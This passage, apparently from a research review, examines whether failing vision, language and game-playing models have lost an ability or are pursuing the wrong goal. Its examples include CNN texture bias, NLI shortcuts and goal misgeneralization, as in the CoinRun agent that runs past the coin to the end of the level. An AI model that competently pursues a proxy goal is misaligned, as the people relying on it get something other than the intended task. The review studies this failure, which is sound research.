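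Part of the drop reflects lower confidence, because the scoring accepted a correct answer only if the network gave it a probability above 50%. When the researchers scored the most probable answer, whatever its probability, the standard ResNet50's score without local shape rose from 28% to 36%.

### Whether shuffling breaks the classifier

A photograph cut into 36 shuffled squares is a very unnatural input, with straight seams everywhere and pieces of background next to pieces of the object. People still recognized most of the objects, so the squares must contain enough information to identify them. The standard ResNet50 could not use much of that information in this form. It may depend on local shape, or its abilities may have failed on the shuffled pictures.

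Burgert and colleagues tested part of this worry. They drew the seam lines of a shuffled photograph over the original, leaving every square in its place. The figures below are for 4 by 4 and 8 by 8 grids. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer CNN.

| | Lines only, 4×4 | Shuffled, 4×4 | Lines only, 8×8 | Shuffled, 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, standard training | 81% | 55% | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 87% | 84% | 55% | 34% |
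| ConvNeXtV2 | 96% | 86% | 91% | 35% |

With the 8-by-8 grid, the lines alone caused about half of the standard ResNet50's loss, although every part of the object was still in place. This looks like the effect Jain and colleagues found when they blacked out squares and the same kind of network predicted "crossword puzzle". Burgert and colleagues point out that the lines also interrupt some contours, and that shuffling did more damage than the lines. So seams cannot be the whole explanation, especially for ConvNeXtV2, which lost little from the lines and a great deal from the shuffling. But the 28% figure does not measure only dependence on local shape.

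The modern training recipe raised that figure to 62% without changing the network's architecture. Burgert and colleagues take this to mean that better training reduces the dependence on local shape. Yet the recipe includes CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, and random erasing, which blanks out a rectangle. The recipe therefore trained the network to recognize objects from fragments with hard edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities between training and test may have affected their results.

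Modern training barely helped with the 8-by-8 lines, where the two ResNet50s scored 54% and 55%, but it helped considerably with the shuffled squares. So the gain probably came less from getting used to seams than from learning to recognize an object by its scattered pieces. The 62% score shows that a ResNet50 can learn to do this, but we can infer little from it about what the standard ResNet50 uses in an ordinary photograph, just as we could infer little about Hooker and colleagues' original networks from the retrained ones.

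The comparison between cues is also uneven, since smoothing a photograph is a much milder edit than shuffling it. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to match the damage. They replaced shuffling with a smooth distortion that bends the image without cutting it, and they removed texture by blurring. To compare the two edits, they described every image with simple measurements of its patterns at several scales. From these they calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an edit is then:

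damage = 1 − J(edited images) / J(original images)

Jiang and colleagues found that all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending at similar levels of damage. They conclude that CNNs depend more on texture than on shape, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues found.

This result depends on the chosen edits too. Blurring softens outlines as well as textures, and in Jiang and colleagues' checks it lowered one measure of preserved shape to 0.57, where 1 means no change. Geirhos and colleagues found that a network they trained to classify by shape was more sensitive to blurring than a standard network, possibly because it relied on sharp edges. A network can therefore do worse on blurred images because it depends on shape. The simple measurements behind J also may not capture what people or networks use to tell categories apart.

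### What remains of the texture-bias claim

When a standard CNN's answer matches one of the two cues in a cue-conflict image, it usually matches the texture, and does so too often for random errors to explain. It is much less certain that these networks recognize ordinary photographs mainly by texture, because the result depends on how the images are edited.

The best evidence for the original method is an experiment in which Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the ordinary images. The training images came from a different style-transfer program than the test images, so the network could not have raised its score just by learning one program's quirks. Such a large change in the predicted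 direction would be hard to explain if the test measured only breakdown.

But the network also learned from the repainted images to recognize shapes under a strange surface. The standard ResNet-50 had the right class among its top five answers for only 16.4% of repainted photographs, compared with 79.0% for the network trained on them. The standard network may have answered "elephant" because it could not make out the cat, or it may have failed on the repainted photographs because it relied on surface texture. To decide between these explanations, researchers need to test whether the same network can report the shape when asked, as some have done by prompting vision-language models.

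These images also give texture an unfair advantage, because style transfer spreads it over the background as well as the object. When Geirhos and colleagues ran a control with texture only inside the object's silhouette, the CNNs' texture bias was weaker. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, likewise removed the background texture and found that shape bias rose substantially across 86 networks. The increase was about as large as that from training on repainted images, although the networks were unchanged.

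Doshi and colleagues also designed a test of shape recognition that does not set shape against texture. An image generator produces two pictures from the same 16 square patches, which form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Unlike Burgert and colleagues' shuffled photographs, both arrangements depict a whole object. A network gets a point only if it names both animals, and random guessing among the nine categories would succeed about 1% of the time. BagNets scored near chance, so the seams between patches do not reveal the answer.

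Training on repainted images, training against adversarial examples, and forcing most of a network's units to stay inactive all raised shape bias, but none improved the anagram score much. Two networks with similar ImageNet accuracy (76% and 75%) scored 24% and 78% on the anagrams.

In Kim and colleagues' seemingly different results for repainted images, a ResNet-50 trained on both repainted and ordinary images had a shape sensitivity of 0.73, up from 0.56. But their outlines include the contours of an object's parts, while the anagrams require a network to use the arrangement of the parts. Training on repainted images may well improve a network's use of contours without improving its use of arrangement. *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement in this field to confusing sensitivity to local contours with an understanding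 of overall shape.

Very simple images avoid some of these problems. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, trained small networks from scratch on squares filled with stripes and circles filled with dots, so either cue was enough to tell the two classes apart. The texture stayed inside the object. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the networks' answers followed the texture. The test had no "neither" option, but a broken network would be right about half the time, and these networks were mostly wrong. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, which agrees with the result of the swap. However, squares and circles are very different from photographs, and a preference in small networks may not carry over to large ones.

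Kayyam argues that the bias comes from convolution itself and that only new architectures will remove it. The evidence for this is weak. Texture alone was also the better cue for the experiment's networks without convolution. ResNet-50 can have a shape bias of 22% or 81% depending on its training images. Inception v3, a CNN on Kim and colleagues' list, scored 50% after standard training on ImageNet.

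## Whether the system can still do the intended task on the same input

Researchers can test whether a system that answers "elephant" for a cat with elephant skin can also recognize the cat by trying to get it to report the shape in the same picture. If it can, its first answer was probably a default and not a sign of incapacity. Retained ability here means that the system can do the intended task on the edited input when researchers prompt it or lightly train it to do so. This is close to the quick-tuning condition in Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization.

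### Asking for shape or texture

Unlike an ordinary image classifier, a vision-language model takes instructions, since it answers written questions about pictures. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave many such models the cue-conflict images from Geirhos and colleagues' experiment. When asked neutrally which of 16 categories best described the image, the models showed a shape bias of between 52.9% and 73.8%.

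The researchers then asked about the same images with prompts that favored shape or texture. They wrote some prompts by hand and had a language model search for better ones. In one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, the shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt. The share of answers that matched either cue hardly changed. If the prompts had only confused the model, more of its answers would have matched neither cue.

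If the same images matched a cue under both prompts, the model must have switched between texture and shape on at least 23% of them. It could evidently use either cue on those images, so its answer to the neutral question was a default. The result is ambiguous for the remaining images, because the model may have been unable to use the other cue or the prompt may have failed to redirect it. The same ambiguity applies to people. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore shape, their shape bias fell only to about 70%, but some of them may not have recognized the texture.

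The models' confidence was a poor indicator of what they could do. InternVL-Chat 1.1 put nearly all its probability on one option, but a different prompt could often change which option that was. Gavrikov and colleagues searched for prompts using the test images, so the range from 49% to 72% shows what is possible on those images. A fixed prompt might have a smaller effect on new ones.

### Where prompts stop working

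In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026), Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues tested newer models on seven kinds of conflict. Each image combined two or three objects, for example by writing the name of one object over a picture of another, or by taking the coarse outlines from one picture and the fine detail from another. In the strangest kind, they broke two pictures down into wave patterns and combined the strengths of one picture's waves (the amplitude) with the positions of the other's (the phase).

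They optimized a prompt for each cue on one set of object categories and tested it on another. They also trained 32 "steering tokens" for each cue, which are extra inputs that the model processes together with the image while its weights stay fixed. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models, chose the requested cue, as a share of its answers that matched any cue.

| Requested cue | Neutral question | Optimized prompt | Steering tokens |
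|---|---|---|---|
| Written word, not the pictured object | 12.0% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| Picture on the right | 46.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Picture in the background | 47.1% | 63.2% | 97.3% |
| Fine detail | 44.2% | 58.2% | 87.4% |
| Blue color channel | 20.3% | 29.0% | 29.7% |
| Amplitude | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The clearest example of retained ability is reading the written word. The model usually named the pictured object, but it could read the word almost every time a prompt asked for it. A failed prompt does not prove that the model lacks an ability. For the background picture, the tokens raised the score from 63.2% to 97.3% with the same weights.

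But the tokens needed far more training than a prompt does, up to 10,000 steps of 32 images each. The tokens also changed how the model processed the picture, and may have given it a way to separate foreground from background that it previously lacked.

Prompts can themselves cause a breakdown. When Gavrikov and colleagues asked four models to name the amplitude picture, the share of answers that did so rose only from 0.3% to 2.2%, while the share that matched neither picture rose from 4.1% to 28.6%. People who were asked a neutral question named the amplitude picture only 2.6% of the time, so it may be hard for anyone to recognize in these images.

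Giving the models five worked examples instead of an instruction almost never helped. When asked to explain the pattern in examples that followed the written word, the models identified the rule in 74% to 100% of their explanations, but they chose the word on new images in only 3% to 35% of cases. Direct prompts showed that the models could read the word, but anyone who had tried only worked examples might have concluded that they could not.

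### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Older text classifiers do not follow instructions, so researchers have to train them a little instead. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, start with a model that does well on its original test set and badly on a challenge set. They continue its training on a small number of challenge examples and then test it on new examples of both kinds. They distinguish three outcomes:

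- The model now does well on both test sets. The original training data probably lacked examples of this kind, and the model could handle them once it had met a few.
- Neither score changes. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of a weakness in the model itself.
- The score on the original test set falls, whatever happens on the challenge set. The two sets then conflict in some way, for example in how often each answer is correct.

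They applied the method to five challenge sets for models trained on MNLI to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Another team had made most of the items by editing MNLI sentences. The table shows the results for ESIM, one of the two models tested.

| Challenge set | Edit | Result of the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the second sentence | Over 90% of the gap closed, original score kept |
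| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | Over 90% of the gap closed, original score kept |
| Spelling | A misspelled word | Little change in either score |
| Length | "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | Little change in either score |
| Numbers | New sentence pairs about quantities | Gap closed, original score fell |

On word overlap and negation, ESIM needed only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of its original training set. The added phrases are always true, so they do not change the right answer, and the model could have correctly learned just to ignore them. The result is therefore good evidence that ESIM could still judge the original sentences. Its earlier errors on the negation set probably came from treating words like "not" as signs of a contradiction. It may well still do this on sentences without the added phrase, which these tests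 would not reveal.

The spelling and length results are weaker evidence of incapacity than Liu and colleagues' second outcome suggests. Before the extra training, ESIM scored only 2.5% lower on the length set than on the original test, so extra training could recover little. The spelling result is more convincing because a version of ESIM that also processed individual letters did no better after the extra training.

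### When tuning teaches a shortcut

A typical item in the numbers set states that Tim has 350 pounds of cement and asks whether it follows that he has less than 750. The team that built the set had concluded that models could not reason about quantities. Yet ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples, and the other model, DA, did so after 750. Liu and colleagues thought it unlikely that a model could learn arithmetic from so few examples, and they found three rules that do well without any:

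- If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This is right for all 1,235 such items.
- If the second sentence contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral". This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 items.
- If only the first sentence does, answer "entailment". This is right for 2,466 of 3,697 items.

Together the rules correctly label 6,233 of the 7,596 items, or 82%. They would also explain why performance on the original data fell. Most ordinary sentence pairs presumably contain neither phrase, and a model that had learned to call such pairs contradictions would mislabel many of them.

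The extra training therefore probably taught ESIM a new shortcut and showed nothing about whether it can do arithmetic. A set in which every item has the same answer would be even easier to exploit. Liu and colleagues mention an antonym set where "contradiction" is always correct.

They suspected another shortcut in Adversarial SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions with a misleading sentence at the end of each passage. For example, one question asks where Super Bowl 50 took place, and the passage ends with a sentence placing "Champ Bowl 40" in Chicago. After training on 400 such examples, a model called BiDAF closed more than 60% of the gap between its scores on the original and adversarial questions, but it did worse on the original ones. It may just have learned to ignore the last sentence of each passage.

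In *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) checked this suspicion with a different model by shuffling the sentences in each passage. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by overlap with the correct answer.

| | Misleading sentence last | Sentences shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 71.0 | 69.1 |
| After 700 randomly chosen examples | 81.3 | 73.9 |
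| After the 500 most ambiguous examples | 83.4 | 76.0 |

With randomly chosen examples, the model gained 10.3 points when the misleading sentence came last but only 4.9 when it could be anywhere, so about half the improvement seems to have depended on the sentence's position. Training on ambiguous examples raised both scores, but the difference between them remained about 7 points. The model therefore probably still relied on position, although Chen and Tanrikulu suggest that this training counteracts the problem.

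Extra training can also improve performance mainly on familiar material. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (Gupta, Bhat and colleagues, 2021), a model judged whether sentences followed from tables of facts, such as an album's length and release date. The researchers edited some sentences to reverse the right answer, for example by changing the album's length from 46 to 56 minutes. Training on 100 edited examples raised the model's accuracy on such reversals from 53.9% to 79.3% for items from its training data, but only from 51.5% to 57.9% for test items. Its accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 74.9% to 67.4%, and using 300 examples did not help.

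### Whether training supported the intended rule

A system can still do the intended task only if it learned the task in the first place. Models trained on MNLI may not have learned it, because MNLI contains so few examples that contradict the shortcuts targeted by HANS, a challenge set for sentence inference. Besides word overlap, McCoy and colleagues tested two narrower shortcuts. One is to assume that a sentence implies any unbroken run of its words, so that "The senator near the lawyer danced" would imply "The lawyer danced". The other is to assume that a sentence implies any clause inside it, so that "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" would imply "The actor slept".

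The language model BERT got every item wrong when the second sentence only swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". But earlier work had found that BERT is good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues conclude that BERT probably had this information but did not learn from MNLI how to use it for inference.

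When McCoy and colleagues retrained all four models on MNLI plus 30,000 examples built like those in HANS, the models generally did very well on new HANS items. The added examples equaled about 8% of MNLI and covered all 30 sentence patterns in HANS, so the models could have memorized the patterns. To check, the researchers withheld some patterns from the added examples. BERT still did well on sentences that open with an adverb such as "probably". But it scored 0% on passive sentences that imply the second sentence in the pair, likely because it had learned a new shortcut from the passive examples left in its training, which all had the opposite answer.

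The items were solvable. Three linguists averaged 97%, and paid online participants averaged 76%. The participants did about equally well whether the right answer was yes or no, so they were probably not following the shortcuts.

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that researchers should establish whether training gave enough evidence for the intended rule before blaming a model for failing. Their simplest example is a program that works out whether logical sentences are true, where the sentences combine "true" and "false" using "if ... then", "not" and a dummy word that changes nothing. A learner that had never seen "not false" would have no evidence about its meaning. For the test to be fair, training has to include "if ... then" with all four combinations of true and false, and both "not" and the dummy word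 with each value. Four well-chosen sentences of the eight possible are enough to do this.

More generally, they call a training set fair if a simple learner would get every test item right. This learner knows how the parts of an item fit together and memorizes the result of every step it encounters. During training, the models under test must also receive the correct result of every step.

Geiger and colleagues then built a much larger inference task that met this standard, with 500,000 training examples. Four standard networks scored between 47% and 54% on new items, where guessing would score about 33%. One of them had scored 98% on its training examples. Two networks whose layout matched the task's structure scored 80% and 90%. Missing evidence can't explain the standard networks' failure, which Geiger and colleagues attribute to architecture.

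Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, agree that meeting this standard is sufficient for a fair test but think it is not necessary. People readily understand sentence structures they have never met, so it is reasonable to expect models to do this to some extent. Moisio and colleagues trained small language models to translate sentences into logical formulas. In training, phrases like "on the plate" described only grammatical objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". In the test, such phrases described subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned". The models scored 0% on this test, which Geiger and colleagues would call unfair.

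Yet the models did better with training that still included no example of the tested structure. When the training data also contained phrases like "a man painting the spaceship" as both subjects and objects, the average score rose to 32%, although it varied widely between runs. With these phrases only as subjects, the score was 0.2%. Moisio and colleagues infer that variety helps a model learn that different noun phrases are interchangeable. So a model can pass a test that is unfair by Geiger and colleagues' standard, but if it fails, the cause may only be the limited variety of its training data.

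### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

Researchers who study large language models describe the same problem as the difference between eliciting an ability and teaching one. An improvement after training does not show whether the ability is new, either when the model is trained on example answers or when it is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that the example answers can come from a stronger model or a search program. Training on them can therefore teach new abilities as well as bring out existing ones.

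Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much a model learns from the extra training. Before the model trains on each example, they record its loss ℓ, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer. They subtract L, the average loss of the fully trained model on new examples, and add up the differences over all n examples:

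excess description length = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + ... + (ℓₙ − L)

Suppose two models train on the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and both end with a loss of 0.1 bits per question, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 93%. Until a model stops guessing, each question adds 0.9 bits of loss above that final level. If one model stops guessing after 5 questions, its total excess loss is 4.5 bits. If the other needs 500 questions, its total is 450 bits. The two models are equally accurate at the start and at the end of training, but the much smaller total suggests that the faster learner already had most of what it needed.

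A few examples can be enough when they only have to show which of a model's abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues note that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable responses to "What is 2 + 2?", and that a single example may show which kind is wanted. By contrast, if a task requires ten separate facts, each equally likely to come up, it takes about 29 random examples on average for every fact to appear at least once. Learning the required answer format can also produce a quick early improvement, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

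These cases are meant as simplified illustrations, and the measure depends on training settings such as the learning rate. The measure is also harder to interpret for unnatural inputs, because the three rules for the numbers set are quick to learn too. A model that learned them would have a low total even if it had retained no ability in arithmetic. The measure shows how much a model learned, but researchers need other methods to find out what it learned.

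No fixed number of examples separates light tuning from too much. As a control, researchers can train a new network on the same examples. If it improves just as quickly, the examples probably contain an easy pattern, and the original model's improvement is weak evidence about its existing abilities. Researchers can also test the tuned model on edits that weren't in the tuning examples and on versions of the task where the likely shortcuts fail, as Chen and Tanrikulu did by shuffling sentences. If the improvement holds up under these checks, took little training and didn't reduce performance on the original task, that is good evidence that the model already had the ability or nearly had it.

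A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the prompt may have been unsuitable, the training examples too few or the learning rate wrong. The results for the vision-language models depended heavily on the method. Repeated failures with different methods make an incapacity more likely. The best evidence of incapacity is that the system lacks information the task requires. DA, one of the models McCoy and colleagues retrained, ignores word order, so it treats "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor" as identical. It still did poorly on items that depend on word order after training on the 30,000 extra examples, and more examples could not have helped.

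## Game-playing agents and tests between rival goals

When an agent's abilities seem intact but it still fails at the intended task, researchers can ask what it is pursuing instead. They list the goals that would explain its behavior, then build a new situation in which each goal would lead the agent to act differently. Video games suit this method because researchers can move one object without changing the rest of a level.

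### The coin and the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. At least three goals fit this training equally well but would lead to different behavior in two altered levels.

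| Goal | Coin moved elsewhere | End wall made permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Runs past the coin to the wall | Stops at the wall or comes back to it |
| Move right | Runs past the coin to the wall | Runs through the wall and keeps going |

When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles.

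An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the researchers also estimated how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. Suppose an agent would miss an invisible coin in 60% of levels. If it misses the visible coin in only 50%, seeing the coin must affect some of its runs. The actual agent missed the visible coin less often than it would be expected to miss an invisible one, even though it had never met a moved coin in training, so it didn't ignore the coin completely.

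Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced how often the agents missed the coin, and higher percentages reduced it further. However, as with other retrained systems, these agents' success doesn't show what the original agent could do. The original agent may not have recognized a coin that wasn't next to a wall, in which case running past it was partly a failure of perception.

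Such rare levels may have more effect if training gives them more weight. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares training to maximize the average score with training to minimize the largest expected regret. It proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes the average score, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest expected regret. In its grid-world experiments, agents trained on randomly generated levels pursued the wrong goal. Methods that select training levels by regret were more robust, although they did not always find the policy that minimizes the largest expected regret.

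Langosco and colleagues recorded a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck. But they counted these failures on levels like those in training, where the coin was usually at the end, so a low count does not show that the agent stayed competent on the altered levels. The count of goal failures is better evidence of competence, because a run counted as a goal failure only if the agent missed the coin and still reached the end of an altered level. Neither count measures how often the agent died or got stuck on altered levels.

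### Running through the wall

Moving the coin could not distinguish the goal "reach the end wall" from the goal "move right", so the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it ran through it and kept moving right, which favors "move right".

The agent's network has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. The two share the layers that process the image, and training uses the critic's estimates to judge the actor's choices. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. In a separate comparison of 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected the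 agent to stay at the wall, but it did not stay there in any of the 114 cases.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and critic learned different proxies. The agent's behavioral objective depends on the actor, because the critic doesn't influence moves after training. But if training continued with permeable walls, the critic's lower estimates beyond the wall would probably make the actor less likely to go there, at least at first. Anyone describing "the agent's goal" therefore has to specify whether they mean its present behavior or the direction in which further training would push it. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation.

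The critic's estimates also have a simpler explanation. In training, an agent just left of the wall was about to earn 10 points, and the episode then ended. Training never included the area beyond the wall, so the critic's lower estimates there may only be a response to an unfamiliar image. The actor had no training there either, and may have kept going right because that had nearly always worked.

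The 114 runs therefore don't show whether moving right is a goal or a habit. The agents-and-devices calculation is impractical in a game this large, but a specially designed level might distinguish the two. If the only route to the right end began with a long walk to the left, an agent with a habit of moving right would get stuck against an obstacle, while a capable agent with the goal of reaching the right end would go around it.

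### Keys and chests

Another game from Langosco and colleagues comes closer to such a test. The agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and earns a reward, while collecting a key earns nothing. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent did well by collecting every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

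The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. An agent that valued only chests would have no reason to make these detours, since they delay its reward, and a fixed habit of moving in one direction could not produce them. The penalty for delay was small, however, because training discounted rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, which leaves a chest opened 100 steps later worth about 90% as much.

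Occasionally the agent made a worse mistake. The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent would spend the rest of the episode trying to reach them while a chest remained unopened. This looks like both a goal failure and a competence breakdown, since the agent was still pursuing keys but apparently could not tell a key in the maze from a picture of one it already had.

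### The yellow gem and the red line

In one of two maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. This seems to show a preference for color over shape.

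Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with the images. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. In many runs, the agent may therefore have gone to the only object it could see. This probably doesn't explain the whole result. If the agent always chose the gem when the line was invisible, it must still have chosen the gem in about 78% of the other runs to reach 89% overall. (This ignores the runs where the gem was invisible.)

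They built a smaller maze in which both objects were always visible, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds. They measured competence on the altered levels themselves, which the CoinRun study did not do. Trained agents took an average of 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random movement. An agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

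Most agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line. With a blue line, some agents became less competent.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to how computers store color. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in the red and green ones. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel should choose a green line over a red one, and a yellow gem over a red line. To test this, they trained 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds. The agents' choices between green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line. The apparent preference for color therefore depends partly on which channel each network happened to use.

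Some results remain unexplained. Agents trained to reach a red line on a black background could use only the red channel, but when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly. Rare seeds also produced agents that behaved very differently from the rest. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one competently preferred a white gem to a yellow line, and another did worse than random movement when choosing between lines that each appeared in only one channel.

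### Whether choices form a ranking

Testing an agent on a single pair of objects reveals little about its other choices. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested 108 maze agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colors and shapes that the agents had never encountered. They ran each pair 100 times and recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. Recording when an agent reached neither object lets a breakdown show up in the results, much like the "neither" answers in cue-conflict tests.

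They then gave every object a score for each agent and checked whether the scores predicted its choices:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. Circular choices would not fit any set of scores. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often, compared with 50% for guessing. The training did not require the agents' choices to be this consistent.

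Shape affected these agents' choices more than color did, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found. Agents trained on one object and then another also kept some of their attraction to the first object's features.

A consistent ranking may reflect how easily an agent detects each object as well as what it prefers. Black, for example, influenced choices least, perhaps because black objects were hard to notice. Researchers could check this by placing each object alone in a maze. If an agent reaches a black cross quickly when the cross is the only object but ignores it beside a red one, poor detection becomes a less likely explanation.

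### Inside a maze-solving network

In the other maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse went to the corner. They also trained networks with the cheese anywhere in a region around that corner. The larger the region, the better the networks did with cheese elsewhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

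Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the network trained with cheese in the top right 5-by-5 region. They selected 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the top right corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would do so, using three distances, such as the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese. Straight-line distance helped predict the outcome even after they accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that cheese attracts the mouse more when it appears nearby in the picture. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. In some mazes it reached neither the cheese nor the corner.

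The researchers then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high activations followed the cheese. Replacing the activations in these 11 channels with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the most likely move at the split in 40% of 200 mazes. When the replacements came from mazes with the cheese in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the mouse toward the matching part of the maze. Moving the real cheese steered the mouse better, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

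When the mouse goes to the corner, it is unlikely to have completely failed to detect the cheese, because the channels tracked cheese outside the training region. We couldn't tell this from the mouse's route alone.

Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, but the channels may represent only where the cheese is. Editing them would then resemble moving the cheese in the picture. In another experiment that fits this interpretation, they measured how adding cheese to a maze changed the activations, then subtracted that change while the network was running. The mouse often ignored the cheese, and they note that the effect was often the same as if the network could not see it. The edits show that the network uses the cheese's location to choose its route, but they don't show whether editing changes the network's goal or only its perception of the cheese.

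### Game states that training cannot reach

A CoinRun level with the coin in the middle follows the rules of the game, but no way of playing the training levels would lead to it. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide game states into three groups:

- On-policy states are those the trained agent meets when it plays as usual.
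- Off-policy states are those it could reach by playing differently.
- Unreachable states are valid in the game, but no way of playing leads to them from the training start.

They exclude random arrangements of pixels, which are not game states. Moving the coin creates an unreachable state. Changing the contrast alters only how the state is displayed.

Witty and colleagues tested agents on a copy of Amidar, in which the player travels along the lines of a grid, earns points for each new segment and avoids five enemies. They filled in one to four segments before the game began, or started the player in a different place. Filling in segments brings the player closer to finishing the level, but the agent mostly stood still, and episodes often ended before it had completed a single segment. New agents trained with filled-in segments earned 77% of the original agent's normal reward, and those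 trained with different starting places earned 90%, so the altered games were playable.

The Amidar agent's failure looks like a competence breakdown. The agent overestimated how much reward it would earn in these states, and its network's internal activations were unusually far from those in training. An unreachable state can lead an agent to pursue a proxy competently, as in CoinRun, or to do almost nothing useful, as in Amidar. Researchers can't predict which will happen just from knowing that an altered level obeys the game's rules.

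Varying the training by starting each episode with 50 random moves almost doubled the reward agents earned in the altered games. This may be because an agent trained on more of the reachable states is less likely to rely on chance correlations, such as a background color that happens to go with the right move (*Explore-Go*, 2024).

### Easier games, worse scores

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, changed Atari games in ways that mostly make them easier. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, and earlier research had found that agents use the paddle to estimate the ball's height. Blüml and colleagues made the opponent stay still while the ball was coming toward the agent. This should cause more misses only for agents that follow the opponent rather than the ball. They also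 stopped all the cars in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a highway, and removed the dangers from Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo has to reach her joey.

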